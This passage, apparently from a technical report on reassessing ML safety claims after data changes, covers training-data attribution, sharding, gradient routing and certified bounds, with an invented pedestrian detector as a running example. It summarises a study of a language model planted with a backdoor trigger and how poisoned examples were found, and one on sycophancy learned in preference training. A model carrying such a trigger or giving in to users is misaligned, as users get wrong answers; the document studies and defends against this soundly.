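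The change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, by revealing evidence in the gradients that the standard scores had obscured. The researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest removal, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the new loss, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes.

A method can also overlook the cause because it measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues trained a language model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts, and the trigger worked 81% of the time. They searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training. TracIn scored 0.87 when they measured the effect on the model's choice of answer, 0.48 when they used the loss on the whole response, and 0.10 when they used the loss on the explanation. A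 perfect search would score 1, and 0.10 is about what random guessing would get.

Removing the top 10% of examples in the best of these rankings cut the trigger's success rate to about 5% and hardly affected other answers. A team that had measured only the explanation would have concluded that no example was responsible. The right measurement alone wasn't enough, since three other methods scored only about 0.2 with it.

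Programming errors can have the same effect. An early version of Nautiyal's software recorded gradients for only the first 65,536 of the model's weights, which didn't include those for the trigger words, so no result from that version, good or bad, could have been evidence about the method. A planted cause is a good way to catch such errors.

### Behaviours with no single culprit

In other cases, even an exact calculation would find no example responsible. The simplest reason is redundancy, as with two images of the same wheelchair user. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with a few points on a plane, most of them in small clusters. Removing one point from a cluster doesn't move the classifier's boundary, so every clustered point scores zero and only the one isolated point scores above zero.

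If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them likewise changes almost nothing. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the changes to the scoring let several methods recover most of the documents, so the gradients still contained the evidence despite this redundancy. Redundancy therefore probably doesn't explain even part of TRAK's collapse there.

Examples can also have an effect only in combination. Heo and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that two similar examples with the same label partly duplicate each other, while two similar examples with different labels help more together than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, a detector might learn to distinguish wheelchair users from shopping trolleys from a pair of similar pictures, one of each, but not from either picture alone. Removing either picture then removes the whole joint effect, so each gets full credit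 for it, and adding their scores counts it twice. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the pair's definite effect between the two pictures.

The hardest case is an effect spread thinly over the whole data set. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such an effect in the training of OLMo 3, an open language model. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

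The preference data contained about 260,000 pairs of answers. Only 11 came from conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give in to the user in any of them. The researchers tried the probe method that had worked for Goodfire on another OLMo model, but removing up to 60,000 pairs, twice as many as Goodfire had removed, had little effect. A second method picked the 25,000 pairs that should have encouraged sycophancy most, but under the model's normal training settings they encouraged it no more than 25,000 random pairs did.

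Both searches could have failed because the methods were poor, so the stronger evidence comes from changing how the data were made. In half of the pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained models on answers from 15 different pairs of writers, and the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results.

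So the behaviour was caused by the choice of the two models that wrote the answers, combined with a training method that rewards the difference between them. This cause could be identified and changed. Each example looked harmless, as in subliminal learning, and no ranking of individual pairs could have identified the cause.

### What an assessor can conclude

Suppose the company removes its top-ranked images and retrains with several seeds, and night recall recovers no more than it does after removing random images. If the same method also failed to find the planted labelling fault, the company has learned nothing about the images and shouldn't rule them out as the cause. It should repeat the test with a different measurement or method. If the method did find the planted fault, a concentrated cause like the planted one becomes less likely, and the company should look for one that is redundant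 or spread out.

The company can test for redundancy without an attribution method by leaving out a random half of the 4,000 new images. If the images' effects add up, this should undo half of the 0.5-point fall and raise mean night recall from 95.6% to about 95.85%. If the images are largely redundant, recall will stay close to 95.6%, because the remaining 2,000 are enough to cause the fall. To detect a 0.25-point difference, half the size of the original fall, the company would need about 20 detectors in each group instead of five.

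This test can't distinguish an evenly spread cause from a concentrated one. A random half of the images contains about half of any bad batch, so recall would recover by the same amount on average in either case. To find an evenly spread cause, the company has to change something that all the images share. Annotators might have labelled all 4,000 under a new rule that skips pedestrians who are mostly in shadow, in which case no image or city would stand out. Relabelling every image under the old rule and retraining would show whether the new rule was responsible.

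If the removed images pass the comparison with random removal over several seeds, the assessor can conclude that they lowered night recall in detectors trained this way. This doesn't show that they were the only cause or that the remaining images are harmless, because the method can miss images whose effect duplicates that of the ones it ranked first. If every attempt to identify the responsible images fails, the company won't know which ones to repair, but the fall in night recall has still been measured, so the company has just as much reason to reassess the claim about night-time detection.

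## Training a model so that a data change affects only part of it

The effects of a data change are hard to trace partly because ordinary training lets every example affect every weight. Developers can instead decide before training which parts of a model each piece of data may affect. If the restriction holds, some of the evidence gathered before an update stays valid after it. The restriction usually reduces accuracy or requires more computing, and most designs still have some part that all the data can affect.

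### Frozen layers and adapters

The simplest restriction is to freeze most of a trained network and train only the rest on the new data. Picardi and colleagues suggest in their plan for transfer assurance that a team may then not need to repeat its work on the frozen part. That can be true of work on the part itself, but the team would still need to repeat its work on the model's behaviour.

Suppose the company freezes all of its detector except the last layer, which turns image features into a confidence score. To use invented numbers, the frozen layers produce the features 0.8 and 0.3 for one pedestrian at night. The old last layer multiplies these by 2 and −1 and adds the results to get a score of 1.3, and the detector reports anything above 1. Training on the wheelchair images lowers the first multiplier to 1.5. The features stay the same, but the score falls to 0.9, so the detector misses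 the pedestrian.

The company can keep its tests of the frozen features and its measurements of how long those layers take to run, but none of the recall results. It should also check that the frozen layers did not change during training. Many image networks rescale their activations using running averages, and common training software keeps updating these averages even when the weights are frozen, unless the developer turns that off too.

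An adapter is a trainable correction to a model's frozen weights. Developers can remove it to recover exactly the old model, to which all the old evidence still applies. Any output may differ while the adapter is active, so the assurance argument depends on what determines when it is active.

Results for single adapters don't hold for combinations of them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with 800 million weights a separate adapter for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Used one at a time, the adapters worked about as well as separate models trained on the same subjects, but performance was worse in every subject when all four were active. The conditions also favoured adapters, since each had to learn from only about 40 million tokens.

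The company could contain the change more firmly by leaving the old detector unchanged and running a small wheelchair detector beside it. If the car keeps every box from the old detector and adds those from the new one, it still detects every pedestrian the old detector found, so the old recall figures remain valid as minimums. To ensure this, the company has to keep the clean-up step from discarding an old box because a new one overlaps it. The second detector can add false alarms and takes time to run, so the company also has to reassess its claims about false alarms and running time.

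### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* presents a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). Developers split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Within a shard, they add the data in slices and save the model before each new slice. If an example changes, they retrain that shard's model from the last copy saved before they added the example. For a single change, slicing reduces retraining by at most about a third on average, and sharding reduces it by much more.

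With ten equal shards, a change confined to one shard needs a tenth of the retraining. The saving shrinks quickly when changes are scattered. If K changed images fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards affected is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) = 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

for ten images and ten shards. Ten images out of 100,000 would therefore mean repeating about 65% of the training.

Developers can reduce retraining by grouping data that are likely to change together. The company might put each city's images in one shard, because labelling faults often affect a whole batch. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) similarly uses structured subsets to avoid retraining an entire image classifier when a class must be removed.

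Sharding is better suited to corrections and deletions than to teaching a model something new. If the company groups all 4,000 wheelchair images in one shard of 10,000, it retrains only one detector, on 14,000 images, or about 13% of the enlarged set. But if the old data contain few wheelchair users, the other nine detectors will still miss many of them and will outvote the retrained one. Spreading the images over all ten shards fixes this, but then all ten detectors must be retrained.

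The loss of accuracy depends on how hard the task is, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, *Machine Unlearning* reports retraining 4.6 times faster after eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.5 times faster after 18 deletions from a set of digit images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, retraining after 39 deletions was only 1.4 times faster, and the share of images whose right label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

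Starting every shard's model from the same pretrained network greatly reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. With pretraining, ten shards and a harder set of small photographs, the loss was about four percentage points in top-1 accuracy. However, a change to the pretraining data would still affect every model.

SISA guarantees that the repaired set of models is equivalent to one trained without the deleted data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that this guarantee holds only if developers choose deletions without regard to the models' outputs, so it does not cover a company that deletes images because the detector failed on similar ones. The paper proves guarantees for such cases with a modified scheme in which developers draw the shards independently of one another.

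### What a vote can guarantee

Voting also limits how much a data change can affect the decisions, regardless of how the developers chose the change. Suppose eleven detectors vote on whether a region of an image contains a pedestrian, and the result is 8 to 3. Changing the data in one shard can at most switch one detector from the majority to the minority, making the vote 7 to 4. Changes in two shards can at most make it 6 to 5, so they can't alter the decision, no matter how many images they involve. Changes in three shards can make it 5 to 6, which reverses the decision.

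Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove the general rule:

changed members tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the difference must first be reduced by one.

The company can use this rule before it retrains. If 97% of the decisions on its unlabelled driving footage have a margin of at least five votes, a change confined to two shards can alter at most the other 3%. Unlike a forecast made by reading the data, this forecast can rule out changes to particular decisions. It covers only the footage the company has checked, and the unchanged decisions may still be wrong.

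The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, and on about 39,000 images of German road signs. The last column gives the number of changes for which the vote is still provably correct on at least half the test images.

| Data and permitted change | Shards | Accuracy of one member (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes tolerated |
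|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Road signs, images added or removed | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Road signs, images added or removed | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| Road signs, labels changed | 50 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 25 |
| Road signs, labels changed | 400 | 83.6 | 95.8 | 176 |

The last two rows are much better because all the members share features learned from the full set of images without using the labels. The guarantee therefore covers only changes to labels, since a new image could alter the shared features and, through them, every member. That may be enough for a company that only corrects its annotators' mistakes.

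Small details can let a data change affect more members than intended. Levine and Feizi use each image's pixels to assign it to a shard, so editing an image can move it to another shard and affect two members. They also found that the code they had adapted scaled the images using constants calculated from the entire training set. Any change to the data would have altered those constants and therefore every member, so they calculated separate constants for each shard.

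*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping subsets instead. On the road signs, this raises the share of test images with a guarantee by up to 4.8 percentage points at the same accuracy. But several members then train on each image, so a change requires more retraining.

### A separate component for each source

Large generative models can give each data source its own component on top of a shared base. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, work out when taking out a component gives exactly the model that developers would have built without that source. They prove that three conditions are enough:

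- the settings and the base model stay the same whichever sources are present
- each component depends only on its own source, the shared settings and random numbers assigned to that source
- a fixed rule produces the output from the components present and nothing else

They built an image generator this way from SDXL, a pretrained model, with one adapter for each of nine sources: four invented artists and five invented characters. For each prompt, the generator uses

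weights = base weights + w₁ × adapter 1 + w₂ × adapter 2 + …

The prompt's relevance to each source is scored using only that source's data, and the fixed rule turns the scores into w₁, w₂ and so on. When a prompt needed both a character and an artist's style, the best version produced both in 64% of images, compared with 26% for the best earlier design that met the conditions and 21% for a single adapter trained on all nine sources. However, its images matched the rest of the prompt slightly less well than the single adapter's did.

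In all 72 removals tested for each of seven versions, the images matched, bit for bit, those from a separate process that loaded only the remaining components. This check reloads stored adapters without retraining them, so it tests the third condition but not the second. When the researchers replaced the fixed rule with a selector trained on all the sources, removal was no longer exact. The selector's weights differed from those of a properly rebuilt model for every image, even when the prompt was unrelated to the removed source.

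Even when a source can be removed exactly, adding or removing one can change the influence of the others, because the sources compete for weight. In the basic version of the rule, a source's share of one part of a prompt is its relevance divided by the sum of all the sources' relevances and a constant. With a constant of 1, a single source with a relevance of 3 gets 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. If a new source with a relevance of 2 joins, the old one's share falls to 3/(3 + 2 + 1), or 3/6, although its adapter hasn't changed. The company would therefore still have to test the model after a change, even though it would know exactly which model it had.

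Murata and colleagues also apply their conditions to modular language models. In FlexOlmo, each data owner adds an expert (a component trained on their own data) to a shared public model, and a router decides which experts handle each token. This design meets the conditions unless the developers also tune the router on public data chosen to resemble each owner's data, as they did for their main model. Branch-Train-Merge weights its experts partly by an average calculated from all of them, and starts later experts from averages of earlier ones. In both cases, traces of a data source can remain after its expert is removed. Nobody has measured how large these traces are in FlexOlmo.

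### Steering data into chosen weights

Gradient routing trains a single network but limits which weights each example can update. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which blocks parts of the gradient according to the kind of example. In its simplest form, the update is

new weight = old weight − η × m × gradient

where m is 1 if this kind of example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. The network still uses all its weights to process the example.

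In a language model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small region and then deleted the region. The loss on virology texts rose by 1.69, but the loss on ordinary web text rose by 1.94, so the rest of the network had evidently come to rely on the region. A short fine-tuning on web text repaired most of this damage, leaving the loss on web text 0.03 above its original level. The loss on virology texts was still 0.18 above its original level, even after further training on two virology examples. The repair is itself a problem for assurance, because it is another round of training whose effects the earlier tests don't cover.

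In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoid the repair by switching the region off for some of the ordinary text during training, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and routed the biology articles to a small part of each layer. After they deleted this part, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without those articles, probably because the deleted part had also absorbed some biology from articles with other labels. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general subjects.

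They also measured leakage into the shared weights, using smaller models that learned English and Spanish. They left some Spanish text unlabelled, so that it could update any weight, deleted the Spanish region, and asked how much Spanish text would have taught an ordinary model as much as remained:

leakage = equivalent tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled tokens

In the largest of these models, with 64 million weights, 144 million unlabelled tokens left as much knowledge of Spanish as 965,000 tokens would have in ordinary training, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models. This measure doesn't show whether the model's English changed. Training on either language also updated the shared word representations.

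Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. Each model has a shared core and a small module for each specialist subject. One training run produces five versions with different subjects enabled, using a fifth of the computing needed to train five separate models. The modules also combine better than adapters do. When half the labels were missing, the models retained much less of the unwanted subjects than models trained on filtered data did. The researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they don't know whether the separation survives later stages such as training on human feedback.

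In this design, specialist data also trains the core. In the main experiment, virology text always updated the virology module and updated the core about half the time. Blocking the core updates would force the module to learn virology alone, and it would learn less well. Because the core also learns from this text, correcting the virology data and retraining from the beginning changes the core too. A developer can instead freeze the core and retrain only the module, which contains the change to the same extent as an adapter does.

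### Prototype Language Models

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, make the influence of data easier to trace but don't confine it. Their model, PRISM, builds each prediction from a few prototypes, learned patterns that each resemble a group of training passages. The scores for the next token are

scores = W r + a₁ W p₁ + a₂ W p₂ + …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the active prototypes, a₁ and a₂ are their strengths, W converts activations into token scores, and r is whatever the prototypes don't explain. The models had 130 million to 1.6 billion weights and were trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average accuracy was at most 2.5 points below that of comparable ordinary models. Tracing a prediction to training data was about 500 times faster than with existing methods using the same memory.

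The rest of the network is trained on all the data in the ordinary way, so retraining on changed data can alter every prototype and every prediction. The effects of editing the finished model are easier to contain. If a developer removes one prototype's contribution, the scores stay the same wherever that prototype was inactive, given the same preceding text. The developer could therefore keep earlier test results for prompts on which the prototype never became active. Ley and colleagues report removing unwanted behaviours this way without measurably harming text quality.

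### Demonstrating containment to an assessor

In these designs, data can affect more than one component through a selector, a base model, scaling constants or an incorrect routing label, even if a diagram shows the components as separate. The developer should therefore start by listing everything that more than one component uses, including thresholds and settings chosen on pooled data, and state what would change each item.

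For designs that promise exact containment, the developer can then run tests with yes-or-no answers:

1. Compare checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) to show that the files of the supposedly unaffected components haven't changed.
2. Retrain one of those components after the data change, using its own data and seed, and check that the weights come out identical. This catches leaks that reloading a stored copy would miss.
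3. Switch off the changed component and check that the outputs on stored inputs are identical to those from before the update.
4. Make an extreme change on purpose, such as scrambling all the labels from one city, and look for differences where the design rules them out.

The retraining test works only if training is repeatable. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each shard and use the shard's number as the random seed for training on it. On graphics processors, the developer also has to choose calculations that always add numbers in the same order.

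With gradient routing, an assessor can't expect identical outputs, because the shared weights are meant to change. The developer can report the measured leakage, but a leakage of 0.7% doesn't give a limit on how far night recall could fall. Claims that depend on the shared weights therefore need new tests, or a certificate that those weights changed too little to matter.

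## Proving that a behaviour has not changed

A test shows how a model behaves on the inputs someone tries. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every case within stated limits. The cases might be every image that differs from a photograph by less than a set amount, or every model whose weights lie within a set distance of the old ones. If a company's change falls within the limits, the property still holds.

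Most of the methods below are sound but incomplete, which means that everything they prove is true, but they can fail to prove some true claims. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that a behaviour has changed.

A proof is also unnecessary when the new model exists and the property concerns only a set of stored images, since the company can run the model on them. Certificates are useful when there are too many possible inputs to try, or when the company wants to know about models it hasn't trained yet.

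### An example with two weights

Consider an invented model with two weights, 2 and −1, that makes a positive decision when its score is above 0. For the input (3, 2), the score is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4. If retraining may move each weight by up to r in either direction, the score is lowest when both weights fall by r:

lowest score = (2 − r) × 3 + (−1 − r) × 2 = 4 − 5r

If r is 0.5, the score stays at 1.5 or more, so the decision cannot change, regardless of which data caused the weights to move. If r is 1.0, the score can fall to −1, so the decision could change. The guarantee holds only while r is below 0.8, because at 0.8 the lowest possible score is 0.

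A larger change in a weight isn't necessarily harmful. If retraining produces the weights 2.4 and −2.1, the second weight has changed by 1.1, but the score is still 3.

Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer to find the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network. It takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. The ranges are often too wide because the method treats each number as independent of the others, and these errors build up with each layer. For example, if a network calculates a number between 1 and 2 and later subtracts that number from itself, the answer is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1.

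### Bounding every model that a data change could produce

In the example, somebody has to know how far the weights might move. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, calculate this from the change in the data. The team first states which changes to allow: removing up to n examples, replacing up to n with anything at all, or altering up to n by a limited amount. The method then follows a training run with a range for every weight in place of a single value:

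1. Each range starts at the weight's actual starting value, so its width is zero.
2. For each example in a batch, the computer uses the weight ranges to calculate a range for the network's output.
3. It works backwards through the network to get a range for each entry in the gradient.
4. It finds the lowest and highest average gradient that the allowed data changes could produce.
5. It updates each weight's range accordingly and moves on to the next batch.

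Suppose a batch of four examples has the gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6 for some weight, and one example may be missing. The average gradient is 3 with all four examples, 2 without the 6, and 3.67 without the 1. If the weight is 1.00 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight lies between 0.63 and 0.80. At the next step, the gradients are ranges too, because they depend on the uncertain weight.

The computer finds the worst case for each weight separately. That may mean removing one example for one weight and a different example for another, although a real change would remove the same examples for both. This keeps the bounds valid but makes them wide. Replacing examples is harder to handle because a new example could have a gradient of any size, so developers have to cap every entry in every example's gradient and train the real model with the same cap.

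After training, the team can check individual predictions. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, none of the allowed data changes could have altered that prediction.

The proof assumes that the starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as the step size stay the same. The certificate therefore doesn't cover run-to-run variation, such as training with another seed. These assumptions also make the method awkward to use on the invented pedestrian detector, because adding the wheelchair images changes the order of the data and usually the number of updates.

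The company could instead train on all 104,000 images and ask which decisions would stay the same if the new images were missing from their batches. With batches of 2,600, each would contain about 100 new images, and n would have to be at least the highest number of new images in any batch. But a successful proof would apply to a detector trained in the same order without the new images, which is not the old detector in the cars.

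Sosnin and colleagues bounded each weight of a ten-weight model trained on 128 points, where one label could be wrong, and added up the widths of the ten ranges. Interval arithmetic took 2 seconds and gave a total of 339.7. Treating the whole training run as one exact optimisation problem took 54 minutes and gave 15.3. When they retrained with each label flipped in turn, the weights reached every one of the exact limits, so no method could make the individual ranges narrower.

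Only interval arithmetic was fast enough for the larger tests. In one, the last layer of a small network that distinguishes normal from abnormal retinal scans was fine-tuned using batches of 6,000. The certificate guaranteed higher accuracy than before fine-tuning as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. In another, the later layers of a steering network were fine-tuned on a video with difficult lighting. The guaranteed limit on the network's error rose as more labels could be wrong, at a rate that depended heavily on how wrong each label could be.

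The bounds generally loosened as networks became wider or deeper, and tightened with larger batches. On handwritten digits, voting among separately trained models gave stronger guarantees in every test, but it needed 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for interval arithmetic.

### Keeping updates inside a safe region

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start, before updating the model, by finding a region of weights in which a requirement provably holds. They then keep every update inside that region.

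Let φ(θ, x, y) be a score for how badly a model with weights θ handles input x with label y, such as 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. Let δ be the highest acceptable average. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T that contains the current weights and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

The average is over all inputs the model might receive, not just those in a test set. An update method is δ-safe if the updated model stays within this limit whatever the new data are.

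Any training method becomes δ-safe if the developers project its result into T, which means replacing the result with the nearest point in T. When T is a range for each weight, they only need to move each weight that lies outside its range to the nearer end. In the two-weight example with r = 0.7, retraining gave weights of 2.4 and −2.1. Projection leaves 2.4 unchanged and moves −2.1 to −1.7, which makes the score 3.8.

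This guarantee doesn't depend on the seed, the order of the data or the training method, so it avoids the restrictive assumptions of Abstract Gradient Training. A company with several requirements can find a region for each and keep its updates where all the regions overlap. However, the guarantee concerns an average, so it doesn't rule out negative flips.

A region that contains only the current weights is safe if the current model is, but it allows no learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for a large region, though they found that the largest isn't always the most useful. The two-weight example shows why. If the two weights can move by up to r₁ and r₂ respectively, the decision is safe as long as 3r₁ + 2r₂ is less than 4. Freezing the first weight lets the second move by almost 2, which helps only if the new data call for a change in the second weight.

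In their tests, the search kept widening the ranges of weights that hardly mattered. They got much better results by using a small sample of the next task to decide which weights to leave free. In a test on handwritten digits, this raised accuracy on the next task from 20% to 73%. The company's wheelchair images would be a suitable sample.

#### The correction for a limited test set

Nobody can measure the average over all possible inputs, so the researchers use N test examples and add a safety margin. For scores between 0 and 1, the requirement becomes

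worst average score on the test set ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. Night recall must be at least 95%, so δ is 5%. With the 2,000 pedestrians in the night test and β at 5%, the margin is 2.7 points, and the worst miss rate in the region must be no more than 2.3%. The old detector in the earlier comparison missed 3.9%, so the company couldn't certify even the weights it already has. It would need about 12,400 night pedestrians to do that, and more before it could allow the weights to move.

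This formula gives a looser bound than necessary for simple counts of hits and misses. An exact binomial calculation from the same 2,000 pedestrians puts the old detector's recall at 95.3% or higher, which leaves 0.3 points for changes in the weights. With either calculation, the statistical guarantee holds only if the company checks the region on images that it did not use to choose that region.

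#### Results and limits

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. Its accuracy was competitive with standard methods for preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks, which offer no guarantee. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, about 13 of them spent finding the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

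The experiments on small photographs updated only the final part of a pretrained network. Other experiments trained classifiers for hate speech and for the sentiment of reviews on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) from commercial language models. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new one. But only a single layer on top of the embeddings could change, so these results do not cover retraining the language models themselves.

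Depth is the main obstacle, because the bounds grow quickly from layer to layer unless the early ranges are very narrow. In a deep network, the method may effectively freeze the early layers.

### Reusing an old proof

Some verifiers are complete, meaning that, given enough time, they either prove a property or find a counterexample. They usually work by splitting the problem into parts. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) illustrates this with a tiny network whose input lies between −5 and 3 and whose output must stay between −2 and 12. Interval arithmetic on the whole input range gives an output between 0 and 13, which is too wide to prove the property. Splitting the inputs at −1 gives outputs of 2 to 10 for one part and 0 to 5 for the other, and since both ranges are within the limits, the property is proved.

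Harder problems can need hundreds of splits, which form a tree. After retraining, the old bounds no longer apply, but the same splits may still work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the old tree, removes the splits that helped little, and recalculates the bounds for the new network. The resulting proof is as strong as a fresh one, and the old tree affects only how long the proof takes.

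The tests used networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, after rounding their weights to fewer digits. Verification was on average 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds.

They also changed every weight at random by up to a set percentage. The table gives the average speed-up for each image classifier. A figure below 1 means reusing the old tree was slower than starting again.

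| Network | Neurons | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, standard | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The benefit shrinks because a larger change makes the old splits less suitable for the new network, and the verifier wastes time on them. Ugare and colleagues prove that, for changes to the last layer, the old tree is enough if the size of the change is no more than the margin in the old proof divided by a bound on the size of the layer's inputs. The two-weight example has the same form, with a margin of 4 divided by inputs that add up to 5, giving a limit of 0.8.

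A different verifier was less sensitive to the size of the change. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, changed the weights of ACAS Xu networks by 0.1% to 5%. Reusing the old proofs was faster in 81% of cases and halved the total time. Between 86% and 89% of the proofs for individual branches carried over, with no clear decline as the changes grew. These networks have only 300 neurons, though. In every case, verification also gave the same answer before and after the change, so the tests don't show how reuse performs when an update breaks a property.

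Neither study retrained a network on new data. Ugare and colleagues say that even their 2% changes alter a network more than typical fine-tuning does, so reusing the old tree may help a company that fine-tunes its old detector. The old tree is unlikely to help if the company trains from new random weights, because the two networks' units then don't correspond. Reuse also requires an old proof, which few companies have.

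### Proving that two networks agree

A company can also try to prove directly that the old and new networks behave alike. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compares two definitions of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a range of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the range. They are Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class.

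Differential verification proves ε-equivalence by following the difference between the networks through each layer. Suppose retraining changes the weights in the earlier example from 2 and −1 to 2.1 and −1, and that x₁ lies between 2 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 3. The old score then ranges from 1 to 7, and the new one from 1.2 to 7.4. These two ranges alone show only that the scores differ by at most 6.4. Subtracting the old formula from the new one leaves 0.1 × x₁, which shows that the new score is always between 0.2 and 0.4 higher.

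For ε-equivalence, Teuber and colleagues' tool was typically more than ten times as fast as earlier tools in eight of nine comparisons. On particle-collision classifiers that developers had shrunk by removing weights, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier. The method works best when the two networks have similar weights, so it suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch.

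Tracking differences didn't help with Top-1 equivalence. When two classes have almost equal scores, a tiny difference between the networks can change which one scores highest, and any large range of inputs is likely to include such cases. The researchers therefore propose a weaker property that takes the network's confidence into account, and they could prove it over larger ranges of inputs. They also prove that checking Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. This means that no known method is fast on every pair of networks.

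The company doesn't want the new detector to agree with the old one on every input, because it added the wheelchair images to change how the detector handles wheelchair users. Agreement would also preserve the old detector's mistakes, so a proof of equivalence is valuable only on inputs where the old detector was already good enough.

### The gap to a deployed detector

The largest network that Ugare and colleagues verified from input to output had 9,508 neurons and classified digits from images of 784 pixels. A frame of high-definition video holds thousands of times as many numbers. A detector also has to draw boxes and discard duplicates, which a proof about a classifier's scores doesn't cover. The exact bounds on training are much further from practical use, since computing them took almost an hour for ten weights.

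The certificates for larger networks all depend on freezing most of the weights. Sosnin and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of the steering network, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze everything that produced the embeddings. The company could freeze every layer of its detector except the last and treat the frozen features as the input. It could then certify how much the last layer's weights can change before night recall is at risk. This is realistic with current methods, but the detector may not learn much about wheelchair users if only one layer is retrained.

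### Writing down the property to be proved

Engineers must express a property in mathematics before they can prove it. This is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because each network has only five inputs, such as the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft. Engineers can define a dangerous situation as a range for each input and state which advice the network must give. No such ranges of pixel values define a pedestrian at night. Teuber and colleagues call specifying what a network should do "a difficult problem, that is at most partially solved".

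Researchers who work with images usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel in a given photograph changes by no more than a small amount. Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost identical to the original, so it doesn't cover a photograph of the same scene taken a second later.

Another option is to define the property through labelled examples, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do. The certificate then doesn't cover pedestrians the annotators overlooked.

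Equivalence is easier to define because the old network is the specification. An equivalence proof can also cover behaviours nobody thought to list, since it compares every output of the two networks over the chosen range of inputs. The company still has to describe that range, which for camera images is again usually a small neighbourhood around each stored photograph.

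## Deciding which claims to reassess

Comparing and testing models produces findings such as a half-point fall in night recall, but an assessor needs a list of the claims to recheck before the new model goes into service. The original plan for transfer assurance had no method for turning such findings into that list. Older work on maintaining safety cases provides part of such a method by treating the safety argument as a network of links that engineers can follow.

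### Following a change through the argument

Safety engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree-shaped diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Goals are the claims, and strategies explain how a goal splits into smaller ones. Solutions at the bottom refer to the evidence, and context boxes at the side state the conditions under which a goal applies. In the assurance case for the invented pedestrian detector, the goal "night recall is at least 95%" would have the night test results as its solution and a definition of night as its context.

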